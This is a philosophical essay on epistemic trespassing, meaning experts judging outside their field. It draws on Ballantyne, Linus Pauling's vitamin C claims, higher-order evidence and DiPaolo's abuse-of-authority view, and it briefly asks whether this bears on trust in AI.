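# Epistemic Trespassing: Deference to Experts Outside Their Field, and Whether It Is a Model for Trust in AI

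## What epistemic trespassing is and why people depend on experts

Epistemic trespassing occurs when an expert in one field passes judgment in another where they lack competence. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne set out the problem in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). It raises the questions of how far experts may trust their own opinions outside their field and how far everyone else should trust them. Ballantyne's leading example is the American chemist Linus Pauling, who late in a brilliant career became the world's best-known advocate of vitamin C.

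### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Pauling learned quantum mechanics in Europe in the 1920s, while physicists there were still developing it, and used it to explain how atoms bond into molecules. He later identified the alpha-helix, a coiled structure in proteins, and in 1949 his team found the molecular basis of sickle-cell anaemia. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and later the Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear testing. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Biographical Overview*, nobody else has won two unshared Nobel Prizes. By then he had already moved from physics into chemistry and from chemistry into biology, succeeding each time, so a move into medicine was consistent with his earlier career.

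In 1970 Linus Pauling published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, a book for the general public, in which he argued that large daily doses of the vitamin would prevent and relieve colds. The physician Harold Diehl (1971), in *Vitamin C for Colds*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*, noted that the paperback's cover promised advice from "A Nobel Prize-Winning Scientist" and that Pauling had run no studies of his own on the subject. Pauling had pooled four placebo-controlled trials run by others. The public health researcher Harri Hemilä (2012), in *Linus Pauling, vitamin C, and the common cold*, shows that he relied heavily on one of them, a week-long trial with 279 schoolchildren at a skiing camp in the Swiss Alps. The children who took a gram a day had 17 colds, against 31 in the placebo group. Hemilä thinks the trial was technically good and that Pauling was right to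 take it seriously. Pauling's mistake was to apply the result to everybody.

Later trials support this. *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold* (Douglas and Hemilä, 2005) reviewed 55 studies. In the 23 that followed ordinary communities, people who took vitamin C every day caught as many colds as people who took a placebo, though their colds were slightly shorter (by 8% in adults and 14% in children). In six trials with marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under severe cold or exertion, including the Swiss skiing camp, the vitamin halved the number of colds. So Pauling was wrong about the general public but right that the vitamin does something, and the trial he relied on did show a large effect in the kind of people it studied.

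His claims about cancer fared worse. With the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron, Pauling compared 100 terminal patients who had received vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who had not, and reported that the treated patients lived longer. Nobody had assigned these patients to their groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. (The two men had wanted to do better. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* records that they applied to the US National Institutes of Health for money to run randomized trials, and that the institutes turned down every application.)

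The Mayo Clinic then ran two randomized trials. In the first, reported in *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (1979), doctors gave patients with advanced cancer either 10 grams of vitamin C a day or a lactose placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who received which. Among the 123 patients they could evaluate, median survival was about seven weeks, and the two groups' survival curves were nearly identical. Pauling objected that many of these patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought would blunt the vitamin's effect. The clinic therefore recruited 100 patients with advanced colorectal cancer who had never had chemotherapy. *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985) reports that the vitamin again had no advantage, either in survival or in the time before the disease progressed. Pauling was still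 defending the treatment a year later, against the Mayo oncologist Charles Moertel, in *Megadoses of vitamin C are valuable in the treatment of cancer* (Pauling and Moertel, 1986).

Pauling could more reasonably object that the Mayo patients swallowed their vitamin C, whereas Cameron had usually begun with infusions into a vein. *Vitamin C in the Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* (Wasmer, Weber and Faes, 2026) explains that only infusion produces the blood concentrations that kill cancer cells in the laboratory, so the Mayo trials did not rule out a benefit from infusions. A later randomized trial added infusions to chemotherapy for metastatic colorectal cancer and found no gain in overall survival. Researchers are still studying particular groups of patients, and one small trial in pancreatic cancer did find longer survival, though *Clinical benefits and risks of high-dose intravenous vitamin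 C* treats that result as exploratory. These findings fall short of the benefit Pauling told the public to expect.

Most of the people he misled were members of that public. According to Hemilä, American production of vitamin C rose from 8.9 million pounds in 1969 to 11.7 million in 1971, while imports more than doubled. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed requiring a prescription for very large doses of vitamins, members of Congress received more mail about it than about anything except the Vietnam War. Ballantyne adds that manufacturers of the tablets helped pay for Pauling's campaign. Doctors were harder to persuade. In a Dutch survey from 1990, only 20% of general practitioners thought vitamin C worked against colds, while 47% thought homeopathy did. Pauling's campaign also did some good, since about 20 new trials of high daily doses appeared within a decade of the book,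 largely because he had made the subject famous.

### Fields, experts and trespassers

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. A field can be much narrower than an academic discipline, and its borders can be blurry, as they are between biochemistry and molecular biology. He defines an expert in a field as someone who, at a given time, has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to weigh that evidence well. Both are required, so someone who has the data but can't interpret it isn't an expert, and neither is a skilled statistician who hasn't seen the data.

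Expertise in this sense means competence, and a professorship or a prize is at best a sign of it. An expert can still be wrong. Isaac Newton held many false views about physics and was still an expert in the physics of his day. Trespassers may be right, but only by luck, because their evidence and skills didn't lead them to the truth. So the later trials don't by themselves show that Pauling was trespassing. That depends on the evidence and skills he had in 1970. He was not ignorant about colds, since he had read the trials and pooled them by a method that was then new to medicine, but he arguably lacked skill. Hemilä remarks that Pauling had no idea how much results would vary from one trial to the next. A chemist can usually assume that one sample of a compound will behave like another, and perhaps that habit made it easier for Pauling to generalize from a skiing camp to the whole population.

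A novice is a person without expertise in a given field, so nearly everyone is a novice in nearly every field. Deference is accepting a claim, or giving it heavy weight, because of who makes it. It comes in degrees: a reader of Pauling's book could have started taking a gram of vitamin C a day on his word, or could have only decided to ask a doctor about it.

For Ballantyne, an expert trespasses by holding a confident opinion on a question in someone else's field. He doesn't object to experts looking into such questions, so Pauling did nothing wrong by reading about colds. Ballantyne and Dunning use the word more broadly in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, applying it also to people with no special training who overrule the experts. But unlike an untrained person, a trespassing expert brings a reputation earned in another field.

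The complaint is old. In *The Apology of Socrates*, Plato's account of his teacher's trial, Socrates describes going round Athens to question people with a name for wisdom. He found that the craftsmen knew many fine things he didn't, but because they were good at their work, they thought they understood the highest matters too, and this error overshadowed their knowledge. Pliny the Elder tells a story about the painter Apelles, who used to hide behind his pictures to hear what passers-by made of them. A cobbler pointed out a mistake in a painted sandal, and Apelles corrected it. The next day the cobbler, delighted, started criticizing the leg, and Apelles came out and told him to stick to shoes. The advice survives in the English proverb "cobbler, keep to your last" and in the rare word *ultracrepidarian*, for someone who ignores it. Apelles was right to trust the cobbler on sandals but not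 on legs, though he had the advantage of knowing how to paint a leg himself.

Two other figures are easy to confuse with the trespasser, and the first is the pseudoexpert. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) defines a pseudoexpert as someone who seeks public standing as an expert and acts like one, but is unable or unwilling to do the job properly, in a field where real experts would do it better. Its opening case is Stéphane Bourgoin, who appeared in the French media for decades as an authority on serial killers and turned out to have invented his FBI training. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has called philosophy useless but has never claimed to be a philosopher, so he is at most a trespasser. Pauling's case is less clear. He co-founded an institute to study vitamins and health and spent two decades presenting himself as a researcher in what he called orthomolecular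 medicine, which comes closer to claiming to be an expert in the field.

The other figure is the pundit, who comments on everything and may have no expertise in any of it. Fuhrer and colleagues point out that pundits seldom claim expertise and tend to pose as well-read generalists who can see past the specialists' narrowness. A sceptical listener can guard against both types by looking up their qualifications, but this does little against a trespasser. Anyone who checked Pauling's credentials in 1970 would have found them genuine and about as good as credentials get.

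### Why novices defer, and why it goes wrong

People defer to experts because they have no practical alternative. Learning enough oncology to judge a cancer treatment takes years, and the same person also needs a sound bridge and a correct tax return. Communities therefore divide the work of knowing things, so that each person masters a little and relies on others for the rest. Refusing to rely on experts has its own drawbacks. Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey in which many respondents thought scientists were neither trustworthy nor competent on vaccines or climate change. These respondents overwhelmingly lacked basic knowledge of how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim, and supposed that researchers are free to say whatever they like. Telling people to trust experts less is therefore a poor remedy for the Pauling problem.

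It is hard to know which experts to rely on. Fuhrer and colleagues trace this worry back to the argument in Plato's *Charmides* that only a real doctor can unmask a false one. If that were right, novices could identify experts only by becoming experts, which would defeat the purpose of having them. Aristotle was more hopeful. A customer who can't make a shoe can still try it on and feel whether it fits. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has since listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use, including an expert's track record.

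Aristotle's test works when the customer can feel the result, but much expert advice does not meet that condition. When a political forecaster says that something "may well" happen, almost no outcome can prove the forecast wrong. A mathematician's proof is definite, but a layperson cannot follow it. People also cannot tell whether vitamin C prevents colds just by taking it. Diehl described an early trial at the University of Minnesota in which students who took the vitamin reported 1.9 colds in the year of the study, down from 5.5 the year before. That fall of about 65% would have convinced most of them that the vitamin worked, but students who took a dummy tablet reported a similar fall, from 5.9 to 2.2. Without the second group, nobody could have told that the vitamin had almost no effect. Pauling himself cited in the regimen's favour the fact that he and his wife caught fewer colds on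 it.

So novices rely on signs of competence, such as prizes and positions, which give little information about where that competence ends. A Nobel Prize in Chemistry is excellent evidence that its holder understands chemical bonds. It may also be some evidence of general ability or care with data, but a listener would have to know how much those qualities help outside chemistry to judge how strongly the prize supports its holder's claims about colds.

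### Belief, speech and deference

Arguments about trespassing often treat three separate questions as one. One question is what experts may believe outside their field. Pauling could have kept his view of vitamin C to himself and still have been more confident in it than four trials warranted. Ballantyne wants experts to give up this kind of confidence.

Another question is what experts may say, and to whom. Diehl objected mainly that Pauling took his idea to the public before other scientists had evaluated it. He did not object to Pauling having the idea, or to the further studies that Pauling called for. Pauling had written of his regimen, "I do not know how effective this regimen really is", yet in the same book he hoped that his arguments would bring it into widespread use. A private belief mostly puts the believer at risk, but publishing it under the words "Nobel Prize" invites many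 strangers to rely on it.

The last question is how far the listener should defer, and the answer doesn't simply follow from the other two. Someone who bought the book in 1970, knowing only that a great chemist had studied the evidence, may have been reasonable to give it some weight even if Pauling should never have written it. Conversely, an expert who says plainly "this is an amateur's opinion" does nothing improper, but the listener should still discount it.

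AI raises a similar problem. AI systems have earned credibility in mathematics and coding, where a proof checker or a test can often settle whether an answer is right, but people also ask them about their health or their money. The question is whether deference to human experts, including what is known about when it works, is a good model for how far that credibility should extend to other subjects.

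## The view that experts should lose confidence outside their field

Ballantyne argues that experts who notice they have left their field usually have a reason to become less confident, even if nobody has shown them that they are wrong. He thinks this applies to far more people than Pauling, because ordinary researchers trespass all the time. Many of the questions they work on require knowledge from more than one field.

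### Hybridized questions

Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. Answering one reliably requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which killed most of the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each have some of the relevant evidence, so a palaeontologist who is sure of the cause is taking a view on geology too.

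A question can also become hybridized while people are working on it. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated the question of whether people have free will as a conceptual one. They proposed principles about what freedom is and tested them against thought experiments. Since then neuroscientists have reported unconscious brain activity that seems to come before people's free choices, and experimental philosophers, who run studies on how people respond to philosophical cases, have looked at what sways people's verdicts on those same thought experiments. A metaphysician who was well within her field in 1975 could therefore have been trespassing by 2005 without changing her mind about anything. (One could object that free will depended on the brain all along and philosophers just hadn't noticed. In that case she was trespassing in 1975 as well, but had no way of knowing it.)

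Ballantyne lists many more questions of this kind from philosophy. Psychologists now have something to say about whether people are rational, cosmologists about whether there is a God, and evolutionary biologists about whether there are moral facts. He also suspects that university deans and grant agencies encourage trespassing by paying for interdisciplinary research. His case that trespassing is common is plausible, but it rests on examples, mostly from one discipline. He doesn't count how many researchers hold confident views on hybridized questions without the background for them, and the number would depend a lot on how finely one divides the fields. If a field can be as small as a handful of questions, almost any interesting piece of research will cross into another.

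### The argument for losing confidence

An expert facing a hybridized question may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. Pauling mainly lacked the skills when he made claims about vitamin C and colds. A statistician who could analyse any trial but hadn't read the vitamin C trials would lack only the evidence. A metaphysician who has never studied neuroscience lacks both.

Ballantyne imagines how such a metaphysician might reason once she notices her situation. She has concluded that people have no free will, but she knows that neuroscientists have relevant evidence and ways of interpreting it, and that she is at best a novice with both. She has therefore reached her conclusion without some of what a reliable conclusion requires, so she has reason to trust it less.

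Ballantyne turns this into a general principle. If experts in one field accept a claim, but recognize that they lack another field's evidence about it or the skills to weigh that evidence, they have reason to be less confident in the claim. This holds unless they have reason to accept a "defence", his word for facts indicating that they have not broken any rule of good judgment.

The metaphysician has noticed a fact about how well she has judged, which doesn't bear directly on whether people are free. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with a pilot who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she checks her altitude and realizes that she may be short of oxygen, which damages people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that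 pilots doing such sums at that height get them right only half the time. The altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, yet it would seem reckless to carry on as confidently as before. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* has a more everyday case, a detective who is sure he knows who the murderer is and then remembers that he hasn't slept for days.

Not all philosophers accept that the pilot should become less confident about her fuel. Some think she should ignore the altitude, because her calculation is in fact right. Others think she should stay sure about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports being sure. If either group is right, the metaphysician can keep her full confidence too. But both positions have problems. A pilot who ignored the warning and set off with a plane full of passengers would be acting irresponsibly, and one who stayed sure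 of every calculation could count each of them as a success and conclude that thin air doesn't affect her. Ballantyne assumes that higher-order evidence matters, and this seems safer in cases of trespassing.

He then considers an analogy that would excuse the metaphysician. A mechanic knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and another that takes several hours. If the quick test finds nothing wrong, the mechanic can reasonably conclude that the engine is fine without knowing what the long test would show. Perhaps the metaphysician can treat neuroscience as the long test. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic has good reason to think the quick test is enough. The metaphysician has no such reason, because she knows that her question is hybridized and that her own field's methods may not be enough to answer it.

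The reply works, but it depends heavily on whether a question really is hybridized, which the accused trespasser often disputes. In 2011 the philosopher Colin McGinn published a book on disgust, and reviewers complained that he had ignored the scientific research on it. He answered that his main question belonged to philosophy alone. If he was right, he was in the mechanic's position. Ballantyne's wording leaves some room for this dispute. He mostly describes hybridized questions as ones that *require* resources from several fields, but sometimes as ones that experts in different fields could each try to answer with their own resources. The looser description also fits the mechanic's question, since either test could answer it, so Ballantyne's argument needs the stricter one.

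### Testing the three defences

Ballantyne examines three defences a trespasser might offer and thinks they rarely succeed. To illustrate them, suppose the metaphysician argues that people act as they do because of their characters, that nobody chooses the character they start out with, and that nobody is therefore free in the way blame requires.

She would have a good defence if she had grounds for saying that nothing in neuroscience could count against her view, but as a novice in the field she is a poor judge of what neuroscientists could discover. She might point out that her view would gain support if they found that brain activity settles people's choices before they are aware of choosing, and that her argument would stand even if they found no such thing, because it doesn't depend on the timing of brain activity. But evidence in interdisciplinary debates usually points in several directions,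 and other research, such as work on how far people can reshape their own characters, might well count against her view. To find out, she would have to ask people who know the science or learn it herself, and if she learned it she would no longer be trespassing.

A blunter version of the same defence is that the other field is worthless. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he dismisses their claims because he doesn't think their methods are reliable. That seems fair, but astrology is an unusually easy case because an outsider can rely on the settled judgment of astronomers and physicists. Few fields are like this, and researchers tend to be too quick to dismiss work they don't do themselves. Ballantyne, who works on the theory of knowledge, says he has lost count of the philosophers from other specialities who have told him that the Gettier problem, a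 puzzle about what knowledge is, was a complete waste of time.

She could instead say that her own evidence settles the matter. If every step of her argument were certain, no brain scan could make a difference. Ballantyne responds that anyone who says this needs to explain why the debate is still going on. This response isn't always decisive, because people do keep disputing questions that others have settled, and a trespasser may be able to show that the holdouts haven't looked at the evidence. But many of the metaphysician's opponents are experts in her own field who know her argument well and reject it. Unless she has a reason to think they are all missing something, she should suspect that her argument is weaker than it looks to her.

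The defence that Ballantyne expects to hear most often is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. He cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who has written that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. The metaphysician could say that she is trained to find gaps in arguments, and that neuroscientists make arguments too. That training may help her spot a real gap when a neuroscientist moves from "the brain activity came before the person reported a decision" to "the person didn't decide freely". But she can't tell whether the recordings are any good, or how accurately people can report the moment they decided, without background knowledge that people mostly pick up by working in the field.

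Even with excellent skills, an expert from another field lacks the evidence she needs to judge neuroscience, so defending her judgment by appeal to those skills gives her at most half of what she needs. She also has no record of judging neuroscience well. Ballantyne compares her to a classical pianist who has never studied jazz but claims to be able to play bebop like Oscar Peterson. Listeners would want to hear the pianist play before believing the claim, and experiments on transfer of learning give some reason to doubt that skills carry over. Levy and Varley, however, argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, although they think a justified trespasser also needs a good sense of how, and to whom, to defer.

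So the metaphysician has no good defence, but this is partly because the literature on free will is enormous and experts disagree at almost every step. If the question were small and well defined, it could be quite easy to find out that the neighbouring field has nothing to add. Ballantyne's claim that the defences rarely succeed applies to contested questions, and there he is probably right.

### Ways to stop trespassing

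If no defence is available, Ballantyne thinks the metaphysician should usually either learn the other field or stop holding a confident answer to the question. The philosopher Al Mele took the first option, which is harder. After hearing that scientists claimed to have shown free will to be an illusion, he learned enough of the science to judge what it meant for the philosophical debate. Few people on either side have done the same. University training for philosophers shows some signs of change. For example, doctoral students in the philosophy of physics now take the standard graduate courses in physics. But nobody can learn another field for every question they care about.

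The metaphysician could give up her confident answer and still have an opinion on a narrower question. She could stop claiming to know whether people are free and claim only to know whether freedom is *compatible* with determinism, the idea that earlier events fix everything that happens later. Ballantyne doubts that even this question belongs to metaphysics alone, though it looks as if it does. Experimental philosophers have studied the intuitions that philosophers rely on here, and the meaning of determinism depends on what a law of nature is, which philosophers of science study. It isn't clear how far she would have to narrow her question, and the questions that fall entirely within her field might be rather dull.

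Conditional claims are a more promising option. She can say that *if* unconscious processes settle every choice, then nobody is free, and leave it to neuroscientists to say whether they do. Ballantyne considers such a claim to be wholly within her own field. The method is easy to use, though readers can easily forget the "if". It would have suited Pauling, who could have said that if the schoolchildren at the skiing camp were typical of everybody, a gram of vitamin C a day would prevent a great many colds. That claim would have been reasonable and would have drawn attention to the assumption that turned out to be false.

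Ballantyne also suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, but he advises them not to do it alone. In property law, an easement is a right to cross someone else's land for a particular purpose, and he thinks experts can get something similar by working with a colleague from the other field. If the metaphysician takes her view to a neuroscientist who tests it and says it sounds right, her confidence becomes more reasonable, even though she hasn't learned any neuroscience. Institutions can encourage such collaboration. From 1946 until the early 1970s, Harvard had a Department of Social Relations in which anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists worked together towards a general theory of human behaviour. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, accepts the idea but objects that Ballantyne still calls this trespassing.

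Pauling's case shows how an easement can fail, because Cameron, his collaborator on cancer, was a surgeon but shared his enthusiasm for vitamin C. A colleague only helps if she represents her field reasonably well, and Ballantyne concedes in a footnote that a trespasser may not be able to tell whether she does. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives reasons to think this difficulty is serious. A trespasser can check whether other experts agree with the colleague, but their agreement counts for much less if they are all copying one another. How much experts should rely on one another varies by field, so it takes an insider to judge. Levy concludes that ordinary checks on experts help people who already trust the right sources to extend that trust, but do little for people who start from the wrong ones. An easement is therefore most useful to a metaphysician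 who already knows some mainstream neuroscientists. It would also help if she asked her colleague what most neuroscientists would say about the view, as well as whether the colleague agrees with it.

### How much confidence to give up

Ballantyne deliberately leaves aside how much confidence a trespasser should lose. This matters because his principle is much weaker than his advice. A metaphysician who went from 90% sure that there is no free will to 89% sure would have reduced her confidence, as the principle requires. But Ballantyne advises her to hold no confident answer to the question at all, and to support that advice he needs some reason to think that the reduction should be large.

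The pilot knows that pilots at her altitude are right half the time, so she should be about 50% confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a general version of this idea, the Calibration Rule, under which people's confidence in a conclusion should equal how reliable they would have expected to be before thinking about it. The metaphysician, however, can't look up her reliability, because nobody has a list of correct answers about free will against which to check metaphysicians. She would also have to decide whether to count herself among metaphysicians, philosophers who take on scientific questions, or trespassing experts of every kind, and these groups might have quite different success rates.

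It also matters whether the expert lacks evidence or has mishandled the evidence she has. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, separates mistakes people make because their information is incomplete from mistakes they make in handling the information they have, and notes that the debate about higher-order evidence is largely about the second kind. The pilot has all the information she needs and may have mishandled it, while an expert who lacks only the other field's evidence may have handled her own perfectly. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, makes a similar contrast with weather forecasts. A new forecast can oblige someone to be less confident of sunshine tomorrow without suggesting that their earlier reasoning was bad.

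When only evidence is missing, probability theory gives a fairly definite answer. A rational person's confidence in a claim *p* should equal the average of the levels it might reach after she sees some new evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is:

P(*p*) = Σ P(*e*) × P(*p* | *e*)

Here *e* runs over the possible findings. Suppose the metaphysician is 90% confident. She thinks there is a five-in-six chance that studying the neuroscience would raise her confidence to 98%, and a one-in-six chance that it would lower it to 50%. The average is 90%, so she has already allowed for what she doesn't know and has no reason to lower her confidence. If she thought the two outcomes equally likely, the average would be 74%, and she ought to be 74% confident now.

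So knowing that she lacks some evidence needn't make her less confident, provided she can make a sensible guess about what it might show. But guessing what neuroscientists might find, and how much it would matter, takes some skill in neuroscience. This suggests that missing skills are the more serious problem, and that Ballantyne's three cases shouldn't all lead to the same loss of confidence. The statistician who hasn't read the vitamin C trials can make a reasonable allowance for them, but the metaphysician can't rely on any allowance she makes.

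This view may also require people to give up too many beliefs. The encyclopedia describes two rules that Christensen and the philosopher Katia Vavova distinguish. The stricter rule requires people to revise their beliefs whenever they lack good independent reason to trust their own judgment, while the other requires this only when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. They argue that the stricter rule leads to scepticism about far too much. Ballantyne's principle is between the two. It puts the burden of finding a defence on the trespasser, but only after she has recognized a specific gap in her knowledge, which is already some reason to expect mistakes.

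Fantl, reviewing Ballantyne's 2019 book *Knowing Our Limits*, thinks it still demands too much. The book's argument about trespassing is one of five with the same structure. Each begins with a reason for people to doubt their controversial beliefs, such as disagreement with someone equally well informed. Ballantyne then argues that people usually have no answer to this reason, and concludes that the beliefs are often unreasonable. Fantl objects that people can have an answer without being able to say what is wrong with the challenge. Someone who can't find the error in a trick proof that 2 equals 1, usually a hidden division by zero, can still be entitled to think there must be one, because their total evidence outweighs the proof. Similarly, a person's total evidence might justify a confident belief about climate change or the existence of God even if they can't find the flaw in a clever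 opponent's argument.

Fantl is right that this is possible, and Ballantyne allows it for people who think the earth is flat. But it is a risky defence for a trespasser. The metaphysician would have to weigh her total evidence, including the neuroscience, and she has reason to doubt her ability to weigh neuroscience. She would be a bit like a pilot who decides that thin air can't have affected her because she rechecked her sums and they still came out right. The defence is stronger when weighing the total evidence doesn't require the skill in doubt. Everyone can see that 2 isn't 1, and a layperson's confidence about climate change can rest on what climate scientists say.

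### Trespassers who do not know it

The principle applies only to experts who recognize that they lack something, and many trespassers don't. Ballantyne expects this, citing the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overestimate their understanding of it. He thinks an unwitting trespasser has still judged badly, but the principle can't help her because she hasn't noticed the fact that would give her a reason to change her mind.

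Read literally, the principle also excuses people who refuse to notice that they are trespassing. Pauling could perhaps claim ignorance in 1970. By 1986 medical researchers had been telling him for years that he was misreading the evidence, and he still disagreed. It would be odd if he had no reason to be less confident just because he refused to accept that he was trespassing. The simplest repair is to apply the principle to anyone who has *good reason to believe* that they lack the other field's evidence or skills, whether or not they admit it. That would cover Pauling in his later years and anyone else the relevant experts have warned.

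Experts often don't accept the warning to be less confident outside their field. DiPaolo (2021), in *I'm, like, a very smart person*, offers an explanation. He borrows the idea of self-licensing from psychology, in which people do something questionable because they believe their credentials make it acceptable. A woman who gave to charity last month may decide that she is a generous person, and that spending the money on herself this month therefore isn't selfish. DiPaolo thinks experts do the same with their intellectual credentials. Sometimes they mistake a credential they have for one they lack, as when a scientist assumes his training in weighing evidence has made him unbiased. At other times they do have the credential, but it doesn't excuse what they think it does.

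In this way, true and flattering higher-order evidence can lead someone to dismiss the unflattering kind. DiPaolo imagines a man who becomes famous for converting to religion with a truly open mind. Knowing that he is open-minded, he starts to brush off his critics, and his reputation keeps him from seeing this as closed-minded. A Nobel Prize could easily have a similar effect. DiPaolo compares higher-order evidence to a drug that works only once the patient's symptoms have gone, since the people who most need it may be the least likely to accept it. He says that his argument describes something that could happen and doesn't depend on the psychological findings holding up, so it remains unclear how much trespassing is actually due to self-licensing.

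If this explains much trespassing, Ballantyne's advice will mostly reach people who are already fairly modest. He recognizes the difficulty and ends by looking for social remedies, since colleagues can sometimes see a gap that the trespasser can't. DiPaolo has argued elsewhere that a lack of self-doubt can't fully explain what is wrong with trespassing, and Watson agrees.

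## The view that trespassing wrongs the listener

Losing confidence corrects the expert's own beliefs, but most of Pauling's critics object to what he did to his readers. They couldn't check his claims, and many acted on them. DiPaolo (2022) argues that trespassing is wrong because experts who do it abuse their authority and neglect the vulnerability of the novices who trust them.

### Abuse of authority

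DiPaolo draws three requirements from the limitations he sees in Ballantyne's account. An explanation of what is wrong with trespassing should cover the cases that made people worry about it and apply even to trespassers who never acknowledge that they are trespassing. It should also give the trespasser's expertise some part in the wrong, since otherwise there would be little point in singling out experts. On separate grounds, he adds that the explanation should show why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others.

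The physicist Frederick Seitz is a good test case for these requirements. Seitz helped to create the modern physics of solids and was president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1960s. Levy counts him among the allies of the "merchants of doubt", a phrase from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway for people who worked to make well-supported science look unsettled. In 1998 Seitz signed a letter asking American scientists to support a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The letter identified him as a past president of the academy. An article sent with it played down the dangers of carbon dioxide and was laid out to look like a paper from the academy's journal. The academy had to announce that it had nothing to do with the petition.

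Ballantyne's principle implies that Seitz should have been less sure about the climate, which is true but seems a small part of what was wrong with the letter. Seitz also never conceded that he was out of his depth, so read literally, the principle doesn't apply to him. Even if it did, his expertise would play no part in the explanation. A retired plumber who held the same opinions on the same evidence would have just as much reason to doubt them, though a letter from the plumber would have persuaded hardly anyone.

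DiPaolo's account explains this difference. Novices have to take much of what experts tell them on trust, so a person with an expert's standing has responsibilities that the plumber lacks. Trespassers use that standing on a subject where they haven't earned it, and they disregard the people who will rely on them. DiPaolo calls this neglect, which doesn't require bad intentions. A driver who reads messages at the wheel is negligent even if he never thinks he might hit someone, and even if he gets home without doing so. Seitz may have believed every word of his letter. Pauling would have been risking his readers' health even if vitamin C had turned out to prevent colds in everybody.

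Other writers have also treated reliance on experts as a moral matter. Philosophers had argued that scientists owe their colleagues honesty partly out of respect for them as people who know things. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* (2024) extends the argument to the public, on the grounds that the public depends on experts too. Some working scientists take a similar view. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, says that scientists who speak as authorities outside their expertise abuse their authority, because the audience trusts them to use their platform only for what they know. One interviewee was troubled by colleagues who "fluidly move across boundaries" without saying so, and thought it also made them less credible on the subjects they did understand.

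An engineer who holds forth about tax policy over dinner is also a trespasser by definition, and Ballantyne's principle applies to her as much as to Seitz. But few people would think she had done anything wrong. On DiPaolo's view, she is harmless because her family aren't relying on her as an expert. They don't think being an engineer tells them anything about taxes, and they would argue with her just as readily if she had a different job. She therefore isn't using her authority, let alone abusing it. That would change if her brother asked whether a vaccine was safe and she told him that, speaking as a scientist, she wouldn't take it. He might well skip the vaccine because of her degree.

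DiPaolo's account explains less about experts who keep their views to themselves. If Seitz had written his views on the climate only in a private diary, he would have wronged no listener, but he would still have been surer than his evidence allowed. DiPaolo could reply that this is a more ordinary fault, one Seitz shares with the plumber. That seems right, so the two accounts compete less than they appear to, with Ballantyne's better at explaining what experts may believe and DiPaolo's better at explaining what they may say.

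### Warning the audience

If the wrong lies in how experts use their standing, perhaps they can avoid it by setting that standing aside. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta 2022) discusses such a proposal, which the philosopher Mikkel Gerken made in 2018. Gerken's guideline is about "expert trespassing testimony", which is trespassing by telling other people things. Under it, experts should say when they aren't speaking as experts if their audience might think they are.

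Gerken describes two imaginary cases. In one, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming. She specializes in the composition of the atmosphere, but the interviewer asks what warming will do to marine life, and she answers. In the other, a psychologist who studies colour vision, testifying in court, comments under cross-examination on the defendant's troubled social background. Gerken thinks it is morally problematic to make it hard for people to form true beliefs when one could easily have avoided it. Both experts could have avoided it by adding a few words, such as "this is outside my field, but I think...". The guideline would have been awkward for Seitz, because the letter relied on his title.

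In *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?*, Gerken (2023) argues that scientists speaking in public should do more than give a warning. Whenever feasible, they should explain what kind of evidence supports a claim and how strong it is, or admit that there isn't much. He calls this the Justification Explication Norm, and it follows from his view of how the public should listen.

He recommends what he calls appreciative deference, in which people accept a claim because they recognize that the source is credible on the issue at hand. A patient who believes her doctor about an antibiotic in this way won't change her mind over a bad feeling or a neighbour's disagreement. He rejects believing scientists by default. Someone who hears a surprising claim about child development from a stranger shouldn't just accept it if they don't know that she is a developmental psychologist. He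 thinks that checking every source carefully, on the other hand, asks too much of people who understand little of the science.

A trespasser isn't credible on the issue, so appreciative deference should in principle offer some protection. But Gerken allows that appreciation comes in degrees, and the lowest may be only a general idea that science is credible. People who defer on that basis are easily misled by a trespasser with strong scientific credentials, such as a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. The norm is meant to help them by making speakers describe their evidence, so that it is harder to hide having none. It would probably work best against trespassers who are bluffing. Pauling was open about his evidence on colds and still misled people, because he had misjudged how strong it was. Gerken says that nobody has yet tested the norm directly.

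### Expert witnesses

Satta thinks a warning may be enough for the meteorologist but not for the psychologist. He argues that expert witnesses in a trial should not make claims outside their expertise that only a qualified expert could normally make. His main example is a Texas case in which a jury relied on witnesses who plainly broke this rule.

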